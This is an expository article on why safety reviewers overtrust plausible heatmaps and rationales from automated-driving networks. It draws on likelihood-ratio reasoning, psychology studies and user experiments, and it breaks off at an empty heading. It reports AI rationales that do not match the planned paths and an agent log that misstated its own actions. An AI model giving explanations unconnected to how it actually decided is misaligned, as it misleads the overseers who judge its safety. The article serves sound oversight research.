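# Overtrust by engineers and assessors in plausible explanations of driving networks

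## What reviewers are shown and what they must decide

Many automated vehicles use neural networks to drive, and nobody can read these networks' inner workings directly. Developers can accompany a network's outputs with explanations, which are images or sentences offered as the reason for what the network did. Overtrust occurs when someone checking the network's safety becomes more confident in it than the evidence warrants. Safety engineers, who work for the developer, analyse hazards and assemble the evidence for safety. Independent assessors, who work outside the development team, judge whether that evidence supports the developer's claim.

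Suppose a test car approaches a crossing, a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and the network brakes. The developer's staff run an explanation method on the camera frame from that moment, which returns the frame with a red patch over the pedestrian. Beside it they print the sentence "Slowing because a pedestrian is entering the crossing." They put both in the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use (say, a driverless taxi service in one city). The reviewer already knows from the log that the car braked, and must decide what the picture and the sentence add to the case for release.

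### The network and its explanations

A driving network is a trained neural network that turns sensor data into detections, predictions, a planned path or steering and braking commands. In a modular system, separate components perceive the street, plan a path and control the car. An end-to-end system does most of this in one network. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes the source of an error harder to trace. An explanation of a perception network has to account for a detection, such as a pedestrian at a particular location, while an explanation of an end-to-end network has to account for the braking itself.

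A heatmap is an image overlay marking the pixels that some method scores as important to an output. With gradients, the software takes one output number, such as the braking command, and computes how much it would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. A large effect means a high score. (Grad-CAM, a widely used variant, works on the activity in one of the network's late layers and stretches the coarse result back over the image.)

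Occlusion is cruder and easier to picture. Cover a patch of the frame, run the network again, and record how far the output moves. If the network calls for braking at 3 m/s² on the full frame and at 0.5 with the pedestrian covered, that patch scores 2.5. If covering a parked van leaves the 3 where it was, the van scores zero. (The numbers are invented.)

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, extend this idea to planners that take in six camera images and output a path ŷ. Their method divides the images into small regions and looks for a set S that passes two tests. Keeping only S should give a path ŷ(S) that is almost the same as ŷ (sufficiency, scored as −‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖), and deleting S should change the path substantially (necessity, scored as the distance between ŷ and the path computed without S). They combine the two tests because either can mislead alone.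 A sufficient region may be redundant background, and a deletion may change the path only because it damages the image. Each pixel's score is the gain in the combined score when its region is added to the set. Other heatmaps show attention weights, which the network uses to mix information from different places, but Yang and colleagues caution that these weights need not match the evidence behind the decision.

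A rationale is a reason in words, and the words can come from different sources. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe an early design in which a second network learned to produce explanations from driving videos that people had annotated. Newer vision-language-action models generate text and a path together, but according to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some architectures derive both from shared visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes the most detached of these cases, in which Video-LLaVA, a general video model, answered questions about driving clips. It received only the clip and the question, so it could describe the street but had no access to whatever was driving.

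Someone also chooses which frames reviewers see. Atakishiyev and colleagues used six clips and state that they "carefully selected scenarios and asked purposeful questions", which is a sensible way to look for failures. A developer with the same freedom could, without being dishonest, fill a safety case with frames where the red patch lands in the right place.

Kuznietsov and colleagues note that developers want transparency in order to debug, while regulators want it in order to audit and certify. A safety engineer can treat a heatmap as a lead. If the red patch is on a lamp-post, she can cover the lamp-post, rerun the network and see whether the output changes, so a misleading map wastes an afternoon. An assessor who has only the file must treat the same map as evidence, and any error in it directly affects the judgement. A later section covers assessors' duties and independence.

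A release decision covers far more than one braking event, because the reviewer must judge whether the whole network is fit for use, including on streets nobody filmed. Kuznietsov and colleagues class explanations based on importance scores as better suited to single inputs or groups of them. They also note that ISO 21448, a safety standard for hazards that come from a system's functional limits, requires quantitative acceptance criteria or validation targets for each hazard. A picture with a red patch on a pedestrian provides no such figure. How much the picture should change the reviewer's confidence in the network depends on how much more probable it is if the network is sound than if it is defective. The next section works through this likelihood ratio.

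### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it matches what a competent person expects the reason to be, and faithful if it correctly reports what caused the network's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this distinction for language software and complained that researchers often conflated the two.

Suppose that most of the training footage of people crossing came from one junction with a large billboard. A network could learn to brake for the billboard. The billboard would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't properly connected to the task.

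| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | Red patch on the pedestrian. Edit the pedestrian out of the frame and the car drives on. | Red patch on the pedestrian. Edit the pedestrian out and the car brakes anyway, for the billboard. |
| **Implausible** | Red patch on the billboard. Edit the billboard out and the car fails to brake for the pedestrian. | Red patch on the road edge. Editing the road edge changes nothing, because the pedestrian caused the braking. |

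In both plausible cases the reviewer sees the same picture. The reviewer can tell the networks apart only from the edited frame, and one of them will hit a pedestrian at a crossing without a billboard. The picture with the red patch on the billboard is much more useful to a reviewer than a better-looking one that hides the same fault.

Real cases resemble some of these. Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce an example in which erasing a pedestrian from the scene changed a system's behaviour from "Stop" to "Go". *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites research in which Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving policy never used. Jacovi and Goldberg say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and believes the reasons given with it.

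They also think it a mistake to treat faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates a complicated process and so loses information, which means a determined critic will always find an input where the two differ. They propose asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or range of inputs. For a driving network, a method might produce good maps in daylight and poor ones in rain.

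Engineers can test a heatmap method, for instance by checking whether its maps change when the network's parameters change, or by removing the high-scoring pixels and retraining the network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes these tests and their pitfalls. Kuznietsov and colleagues write in their review of explanations for driving that heatmaps "can be fragile and unreliable".

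The maps still carry some information about risk. Yang and colleagues computed three statistics of how concentrated each map was and used them to predict which planned paths would hit something. Given one colliding and one safe plan, these statistics ranked the colliding plan as riskier about 77 percent of the time, compared with 55 to 64 percent for statistics about the number and layout of objects in view. Yang and colleagues' reasoning implies that the tidy red patch a reviewer finds reassuring is a warning sign, because when importance is concentrated in one small area, a small occlusion could upset the plan.

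### Wrong about the scene, wrong about the network

An explanation can be wrong about the scene, by misdescribing the street or what the car did there, or wrong about the network, by misidentifying what caused its output. A viewer can check only for the first kind of error by looking at the frame. Much of the later evidence depends on this distinction.

The failures that Atakishiyev and colleagues found are all mistakes about the scene. They asked Video-LLaVA why a car was turning left when it was turning right, and its answer was that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic. A leading question produced a report of a red light where there was no traffic light. When a car drove through a red light, the model's explanation was that the light had turned green. Anyone who watches the clips can catch these mistakes, but even a model that made none of them would give a reviewer no information about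 the driving network.

Scene errors can be subtler than an imaginary traffic light. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a car going through a junction with a green light overhead, a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a parked vehicle on the shoulder. The light is *active* because it is the reason the car proceeds. The pedestrian is *dormant*, since they don't constrain the car now but would if they took one step. The parked vehicle is a *distractor*, which has no effect on what the car does. A rationale that attributes the car's speed to the parked vehicle mentions a real object but still gets the scene wrong, though a careful viewer could work that out. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 percent of the benchmark's questions correctly. Across models, these scores showed no correlation with the accuracy of the planned paths, so a fluent account of the scene is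 weak evidence even that the model drives well.

Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), warns against confusing faithfulness with a sound argument for solving the task, because such an argument is independent of how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they wouldn't need the explanation. People's approval of an explanation therefore measures its plausibility.

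Somebody therefore has to intervene on the network. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models that generate a rationale before a path. They left the camera images alone and altered the text: they reversed the stated decision, pasted in a decision from another scene, substituted filler or deleted everything. They subtracted the shift in the path produced by a harmless paraphrase from the shift produced by each change, and expressed the remainder as a share of the shift from blanking the cameras. The largest effect was 19 percent for Alpamayo-1.5, the model most consistently sensitive to content. Having some text mattered more to AutoVLA and ORION than what the text meant, since changes of content averaged 3 percent while deletion and filler averaged 16.

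They also compared stated directions with the side on which each path ended. Alpamayo-1.5's path contradicted its stated "left" or "right" in 84 of 155 scenes, roughly the rate expected by chance. A reviewer who saw the path drawn next to the sentence might notice some of these contradictions, although the median endpoints for "left" and "right" were only a centimetre apart. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one data set, so a reviewer would find little wrong. Yet on the same data set, rewriting the stated decision moved the path only about 8 percent as far as blanking the cameras did.

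These edits show that the words have little effect on the planned path. The words could still be true, just as a passenger can correctly say why the driver braked without touching the wheel. To test this more directly, Manalu and colleagues also erased from the footage the object that a rationale had cited, and reran three of the models. The new rationales no longer cited the missing object, but the planned paths did not always change. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's rationale changed from "nudge right" around a stopped truck to "nudge left" for a vehicle entering from the right, while its planned path stayed approximately the same.

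### Overtrust and its measures

Overtrust, as defined above, is a state of mind, whereas overreliance is the act of accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A reviewer can overtrust a network without overrelying on it if the network happens to be right on every frame in the file. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations can lead people to rely on a system too little as well as too much.

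Studies in this area measure four things. *Stated trust* is a rating on a questionnaire, such as agreement from 1 to 7 with "I would trust this system". It is easy to collect, but a rise in it is not necessarily an error, because a good explanation of a good network should raise it. *Confidence* is how probable a person thinks it is that an output is right, or that the network is fit for use. Researchers can compare this with the facts. For example, reviewers who are 90 percent sure of outputs that are right 70 percent of the time are overconfident by 20 percentage points.

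Researchers measure *agreement with wrong outputs*, a direct measure of overreliance, by including cases where the network errs, such as a postbox detected as a pedestrian, and counting how often people accept the error. They also need to count agreement with right outputs, because an explanation that leads people to accept everything will raise both counts. A good result still doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would catch more errors with it, even though the highlighting would not show how the system reached its answers.

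*Release decisions* come closest to the assessor's job. Participants judge a whole network, ideally one with a defect the researchers know about, and say whether it should go into use. Each participant yields few data points, and a realistic file of evidence takes work to prepare, but the other kinds of study can miss the fault that matters most. For example, the network that brakes for the billboard gives the correct output on every frame from that junction with a pedestrian in it. A reviewer who agrees with each of those outputs makes no mistake until they approve the network for release.

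## Why a plausible explanation can persuade without informing

A reviewer who sees an explanation that highlights the pedestrian in red will probably become more confident in the network. According to the theory of overtrust, the likelihood ratio determines how much confidence should rise, and psychology predicts that people's confidence will rise by more. The arithmetic is uncontroversial, but somebody has to measure its inputs. The founding psychology experiments involved photocopiers, zippers and number puzzles, so applying their results to safety reviewers is an inference.

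### The likelihood ratio

Call a network *sound* if it has no fault that matters to its release, and *defective* if it relies on a shortcut or has another fault that does matter. Write R for the event that a heatmap looks right to the reviewer. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(sound | R) / P(defective | R) = (P(sound) / P(defective)) × (P(R | sound) / P(R | defective))

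The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the picture should not change the reviewer's confidence, however good it looks.

Suppose she starts out 80 percent sure that the network is sound, or odds of 4 to 1. Maps from sound networks look right 90 percent of the time, and maps from defective ones 75 percent of the time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Seeing a map that looks right multiplies her odds by 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, which makes them 4.8 to 1, so her confidence should rise to about 83 percent.

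Now suppose she believes that a defective network's map would look right only 10 percent of the time. Her ratio is then 9, her odds become 36 to 1, and she puts the probability that the network is sound at 0.97. Her overtrust is the gap of about 14 percentage points between this and the correct probability. The error is proportionally larger for the chance of a defect, which she puts at under 3 percent when it is 17 percent.

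| Assumed P(R \| defective) | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after one good-looking map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.97 |

She has done nothing wrong with the arithmetic. Her mistake is in one input, and she can't correct it by studying the picture more closely, because the input is a fact about other networks. She would need to see maps from networks with known defects. (The section on blinded review covers how to estimate both rates for real reviewers.)

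A map that looks wrong is more informative here. Sound networks produce one 10 percent of the time and defective networks 25 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.4 and her confidence should drop from 0.80 to 0.62. That is a change of 18 points, compared with three for a map that looks good.

Seventy-five percent may seem high for a network with a serious fault, but many faults affect only some frames. The network that brakes for the billboard may still follow lanes, stop at red lights and keep its distance from lorries exactly as a sound network does. On frames like those its maps will also look right 90 percent of the time. Let f be the share of frames with the billboard in view, and suppose the map looks right in 15 percent of them. Then

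P(R | defective) = (1 − f) × 0.90 + f × 0.15

If the billboard appears in one frame out of five, this comes to the 0.75 used above. If it appears in one out of fifty, the figure is 0.885, the ratio falls to 1.02, and the reviewer's confidence should rise from 0.80 to 0.803. The ratio is exactly 1 for a frame without the billboard, so a developer could add ten thousand such frames to the safety case without giving the reviewer any information about the billboard.

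More heatmaps help less than one might expect, even when the shortcut is in view. Twenty independent maps with a ratio of 1.2 each would give a combined ratio of about 38, which is strong evidence. But if the heatmap method tends to highlight pedestrians whatever the network is doing, it will do so on all twenty frames, and the twenty maps will provide little more evidence than one. Selection can remove even that evidence, because if the developer makes ten independent maps and prints the best, at least one will almost certainly look right for either kind of network. The ratio is then 1 to several decimal places.

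In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) roughly measured something similar for visual question answering, in which software answers a question about a photograph. They scored how relevant each heatmap looked by its rank correlation with a record of where people had looked to answer the same question. The average was 0.32 when the software answered correctly and 0.31 when it answered wrongly. People nevertheless expected a correct answer more often when the heatmap pointed to the relevant part of the photograph. Their predictions of whether the software would be right were accurate 57.2 percent of the time without heatmaps and 56.9 percent with them.

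Those scores compare right and wrong answers from one network, whereas an assessor needs to compare different networks, as some of the experiments on release decisions do. The scores are also average correlations, not probabilities. But people relied on a cue that barely differed between right and wrong answers, which is the pattern the theory predicts.

### Why a reviewer might assume 10 percent

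*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "numbers going up in twos", proposed only triples that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and announced the wrong rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so proposing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess.

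A reviewer who thinks the network brakes for pedestrians, and who looks only at braking frames with pedestrians in them, is like someone who proposes 8, 10, 12 in Wason's puzzle because it fits their guess. She considers how well the picture fits a sound network without considering how well it fits a defective one. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit in people who read heatmaps and assume that the model relied on the features they would consider important. This is a diagnosis in a position paper that argues for replacing much of the field, not an experimental result. Wason's puzzle shows that the habit exists, but not how strong it is in someone whose job is to find faults.

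The *illusion of explanatory depth* is people's tendency to believe that they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil measured it. After seeing examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, participants rated on a 7-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They then rated themselves again. Ratings fell after people tried to explain. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta). Later researchers have reported the illusion in experts as well as novices.

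Part of the reason may be that "How does this work?" has two meanings. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing what a device does, or how to operate it, with knowing how its parts produce the behaviour. "The car brakes for pedestrians" describes what the car does. A heatmap with a red patch on a pedestrian illustrates that sentence, but a reviewer could easily feel that she had learned something about the mechanism. If asked to write out the steps from the pixels to the brake command, she would have to stop after "the network finds the pedestrian important".

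Rozenblit and Keil's participants first rated their own understanding without a heatmap or any other explanation, so the experiments show that people overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, but not that an explanation makes this worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that an explanation could do so when people believe a source has given them a deep explanation but it is shallow.

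People also sometimes accept empty reasons. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and others heard a "placebic" reason, which has the form of a reason but adds no information ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

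| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% agreed | 24% | 42% |

The bottom row matters more for safety review than the famous top row. When agreeing took more effort, the empty reason had no effect. Langer and colleagues had predicted this because they expected effort to make people attend to content. Approving a driving network is a large favour, but a reviewer with four hundred heatmaps judges them one at a time, and accepting each one takes her very little effort.

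The evidence is also weaker than the study's reputation suggests. The small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each, and the effect of the empty reason was that 14 people agreed instead of 9. One of the two experimenters knew the hypotheses. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counts 1,514 citations of the study and criticizes recent ones for repeating it without scrutiny. It cites a partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). In the first study of that paper, with 82 people, compliance depended on the kind of reason the experimenter gave, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that people ignore a reason's content.

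Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to software in 2019. Afroogh and colleagues summarise research of this type as finding that people trusted genuine explanations and placebos with no useful information to a similar degree. If that holds for reviewers, the presence of an explanation affects their trust independently of its content, and a fair test of heatmaps needs a group that sees sham ones.

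Finally, people may take an explanation as a *general sign of competence*. We tend to think better of a colleague who can give reasons, usually rightly, because a person who can explain a calculation has probably done it. Software, however, can produce an explanation by a process separate from the one that produced its answer. Afroogh and colleagues cite studies of language models in which explanations increased people's reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. Readers who judged each explanation on its merits should have relied more on the correct answers and less on the incorrect ones. The explanations may have given a general impression of competence, or readers may simply have checked less once they had an explanation.

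A well-known experiment with brain images is poor support for the idea that a heatmap persuades simply because it is a picture. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that readers rated the reasoning in articles about neuroscience more highly when a brain image accompanied the text, but later attempts to replicate the result, including a large series of experiments by Michael and colleagues in 2013, found little or no effect. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make a related but different claim in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, that a striking graphic can make people feel strongly that they understand, whether or not it is faithful. They offer this as a warning to researchers and don't test it on readers.

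### How a map can come to look right

Trusting plausible-looking maps can do harm because defective networks don't usually produce odd-looking ones. A map can look right for several reasons, some of which have little to do with the network.

The simplest reason a plausible explanation can fail to inform is that the heatmap method itself may barely depend on what the network has learned. Leavitt and Morcos describe work from 2018 by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced all of a network's learned parameters with random ones and computed the maps again. For many methods, the new maps were nearly identical to the old. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using any information from a network. Leavitt and Morcos explain that such maps still look sensible because methods that use gradients emphasise edges, which people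 also find salient. A pedestrian's outline would show up clearly whether the network's parameters were learned or random. For a method like that, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 even between a trained network and one that has learned nothing.

Developers can also train a network to produce better-looking maps. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses CIL++, a network that learns by imitating an expert driver. It takes in three camera views, the car's speed and a navigation command, and outputs steering and acceleration. The paper describes the network's maps as "far from human-readable" even when it drives perfectly, so P(R | sound) can also be low.

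Their remedy was to add a second penalty during training:

L = λ_act · L_act + λ_att · L_att

L_act is the usual penalty for departing from the expert's steering and acceleration. L_att is a penalty that grows as the attention map from the network's last attention layer differs more from a mask. They made a mask for every training frame, marking the vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within a set distance. They calculated the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They set λ_act to 1 and λ_att to 10. The network needs the masks only during training.

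In one scene, a pedestrian approaches and both the ordinary network and the guided network correctly brake, but only the guided network's map is easy to read. A reviewer who saw the two maps side by side would presumably prefer the guided network, although both networks did the same thing on that frame.

She might be right to prefer it. A network that learns to attend to pedestrians during training may also learn to use them in its driving decisions, and results from CARLA, a driving simulator, support this. With 14 hours of training data, the share of routes completed rose from 41 to 79 percent, or to 71 percent when the masks were deliberately corrupted. With 4 hours, it rose from 16 to 65 percent. With 55 hours, it rose only from 70 to 73 percent, which is within the variation between repeated runs, but the infraction score (where 1 means no infractions) improved from 0.51 to 0.70.

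However, if guided training makes defects rarer, the reviewer should account for that in her prior, perhaps by starting from 0.90 instead of 0.80, based on the driving results. Guided training also produces readable maps by design. If sound and defective guided networks both give good-looking maps 95 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and she should stay at 0.90. Raising her confidence again because the map looks good would count the same training twice.

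A guided network can also, in principle, keep its shortcut. Porres and colleagues applied the penalty to the last of four attention layers. The three earlier layers have already passed information between parts of the image, so what the network stores at the pedestrian's position may include details from the billboard. The last layer could then attend to the pedestrian's position, as the mask requires, while the network still acts on the billboard. Porres and colleagues measured driving quality and displayed the maps, but they report no test in which they removed the highlighted objects and reran the network, so how often this happens is an open question.

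Ray and colleagues found the same problem with question answering. They trained an additional module to imitate where people had looked, and its maps appeared far more relevant than the originals, scoring 0.57 when the answer was right and 0.54 when it was wrong. That difference was statistically significant but small, and they concluded that training maps to look human makes them look relevant even when the model errs.

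They had more success when they stopped trying to make the maps look human. They trained a module to predict when the software would fail, and used it to produce "error maps" of the regions that contributed to the prediction. These maps overlapped with the relevant region more when the answer was wrong (0.28) than when it was right (0.21). People who saw error maps together with improved attention maps were right 60 percent of the time when predicting whether the software would answer correctly, compared with 57 percent for people who saw no maps. With one of the two pairings of maps, their accuracy on the software's wrong answers rose from 49 to 60 percent. The gain was modest, but it came from maps that differed between right and wrong answers, as the likelihood ratio requires.

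Ray and colleagues also tried placing the same blob in the centre of every photograph. This is unfaithful in much the same way as the random highlighting Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. The central blob separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the human-looking maps did (a test statistic of 2.35 against 2.56), because the software did better when the important object was in the middle.

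### Claims that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that researchers should use an explanation to form a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. They also recommend comparing each map with a baseline such as an edge detector, replacing visual inspection with measurement, and running controlled experiments on whether a method helps its intended users. As a rule of thumb, they advise more scepticism the more intuitive a picture feels. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends preregistration for similar reasons. He argues that every scientific explanation is incomplete, and that writing down a prediction before seeing the data is a good way to find the limits of one's understanding.

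"The network attends to pedestrians" is a weak hypothesis, since almost any heat map with some red on a pedestrian would confirm it. A stronger one might be that, on 200 frames chosen by the assessor in which the car brakes for a pedestrian, editing out the pedestrian will reduce the braking by at least 2 m/s², and editing out any other single object will change it by less than 0.3 m/s². The network that brakes for the billboard would fail this test on frames from the junction where the billboard stands.

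Suppose sound networks pass such a test 90 percent of the time and networks with this kind of shortcut pass 5 percent of the time. A sound network is then 18 times as likely to pass, so a reviewer worried only about that kind of fault would raise her confidence that the network is sound from 0.80 to almost 0.99 after a pass. The same pass would barely change her confidence that the network is free of faults unrelated to pedestrians, such as a failure to see cyclists at night.

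## Experiments on trust in single outputs

The theory predicts that a plausible explanation will make people more confident than it should. The easiest way to test this is to show someone one output, with or without an explanation, and ask whether they believe it. Researchers have run dozens of such experiments, mostly with members of the public recruited online for a small payment. In the experiments below, participants guessed ages, checked the labels on photographs of dogs, solved mazes and assessed news claims. None involved driving, so applying the results to safety reviewers is again an inference.

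Experiments have produced three findings that are easy to confuse. Some find that explanations raise confidence, some that neither good nor bad explanations change trust, and others that people agree with more wrong outputs when an explanation comes with them. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, an explanation can make a person surer of an answer she would have accepted anyway, without changing her decision. A person who never looks at the heatmaps will trust a network equally whether they are good or bad, without being misled by them.

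### Confidence without discernment

Longer explanations make people surer of an answer even when the extra words don't help them judge it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model had answered a question correctly. The questions came from multiple-choice exams and trivia quizzes, and the models got 50 to 63 percent of them right. For 179 participants, the length of the explanation varied. Some answers came with only a statement of certainty, such as "I am sure", and others with a short reason (about 25 to 35 words) or a long one (about 65 to 115 words).

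Readers became more confident with each increase in explanation length, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.57 when people saw no explanation and 0.54 when they saw a long one, and the statistical test moderately favoured no real difference.

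Most of the participants didn't know the subjects covered by the multiple-choice questions. When they answered the questions themselves with the model's help, they picked its answer 82 percent of the time and scored about the same as it did. An assessor knows far more about braking than these people knew about exam physics, but she can't see how the software reached its answer any better than they could.

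People did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed the responses, keeping only those in which the wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the probability that the model had internally assigned to its answer. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better. Although this was not a new experiment, it agrees with the earlier result on error maps that an explanation helps when something in it varies with whether the output is right.

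Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, looked for the effect within a single decision. They asked 27 people to solve puzzles by working out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Each person answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation of it, and could revise their answer after each. The explanation was either a heatmap made by covering parts of the puzzle or a rationale written by a language model.

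| Stage | Correct answers | Mean confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the explanation's effect depended on whether the AI was right, although a sample of 27 people is too small to settle that. The rise in confidence is statistically significant but small, at a fifth of a point. Everyone saw the explanation last, so some of the rise might come from looking at the puzzle again. A group that saw a sham explanation at the third stage would have helped to separate the explanation's effect from that of the extra look.

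Checking an AI agent's finished work is closer to what a safety reviewer does. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) had participants check the work of an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps. The researchers tested a clearer interface, which set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed, on 12 people. With the new interface, participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was correct than people who missed errors with the older interface, by 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are rough because there were only 12 participants. Both interfaces presented a record of the agent's steps, so the study doesn't show how having a record compares with having none.

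Two earlier studies in the same paper, also with 12 people each, suggest how it happens. People who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. Of three experimental displays, participants found the smallest share of errors with the one that drew the process as a flowchart. In another session, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping basket, and the participant believed the log even though the browser showed only two. A reviewer who reads a driving network's rationale without looking at the path the car took could make the same mistake.

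### Good maps, bad maps and no maps

Trust hardly changed in one large study of heatmaps. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of people in photographs. Most groups also saw a neural network's prediction, and some saw a heatmap with it. The predictions all came from the same fairly accurate network, but there were three sets of heatmaps. The first showed the parts of the photograph that most affected that network's predictions, mainly the eyes and the lines on the face. The second came from another network, which Chu and colleagues had trained on photographs whose backgrounds got brighter with the person's age, so it learned to use brightness as a shortcut. The third showed random blobs near the edge of the picture, unrelated to any network.

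| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the maps as clear and reasonable (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Photograph and prediction | 8.4 | – |
| The same, with the network's own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| The same, with the shortcut network's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| The same, with a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close participants' guesses were to the network's prediction. None of the three kinds of heatmap changed trust significantly compared with showing the prediction alone, even on photographs where the prediction was poor. Participants rated the random maps lower, which indicates that they noticed something was wrong, but they didn't act on it. One wrote that the network had done a poor job of recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

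That participant was right to ignore the random map, because the predictions were good and the map was false evidence about the network that produced them. The result is evidence against the idea that any heatmap will persuade people. It is equally strong evidence against the hope that reviewers will lower their trust when the red patch is on the wall behind someone's head.

The study doesn't establish that heatmaps have no effect on trust. Its margins of error leave room for good maps to have pulled guesses about a year closer to the prediction, and for random maps to have pushed them about a year and a half away. Those would be substantial effects, around 30 to 40 percent of the typical gap. People also spent only about six seconds on each face. (Giving the network a name, Pat, and a picture brought the average error down to 8.0 years, the same as the good heatmaps.)

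*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested a sham explanation much more plausible than random blobs. The researchers showed 320 lay participants photographs, each with a network's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label. Others saw the sham, which was the output of a salient-object detector, a program that marks the most prominent object in a photograph without using the network that produced the label. A further group saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label. A third of the labels were right. Half of the wrong labels were for photographs that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the network.

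| Shown with the label and confidence score | Accuracy on everyday objects and animals | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map (sham) | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The sham did about as well as Grad-CAM on both sets, so people could get most of any benefit of a Grad-CAM heatmap from a picture that contained no information about the network. On dog breeds, which few participants knew well, both the extremal perturbation maps and the similar photographs made people significantly worse at judging the labels than having no explanation.

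Nguyen and colleagues also gave a smaller test to 11 AI experts, who found the similar photographs significantly more useful than Grad-CAM. This result doesn't show whether experts overtrust either kind of explanation. Developers often score heatmaps automatically by checking whether they fall on the object that a person has drawn a box around, which measures plausibility. These scores correlated poorly with how well people did when they used the maps, a result that matters more to anyone who reads a safety case.

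### Accepting wrong outputs

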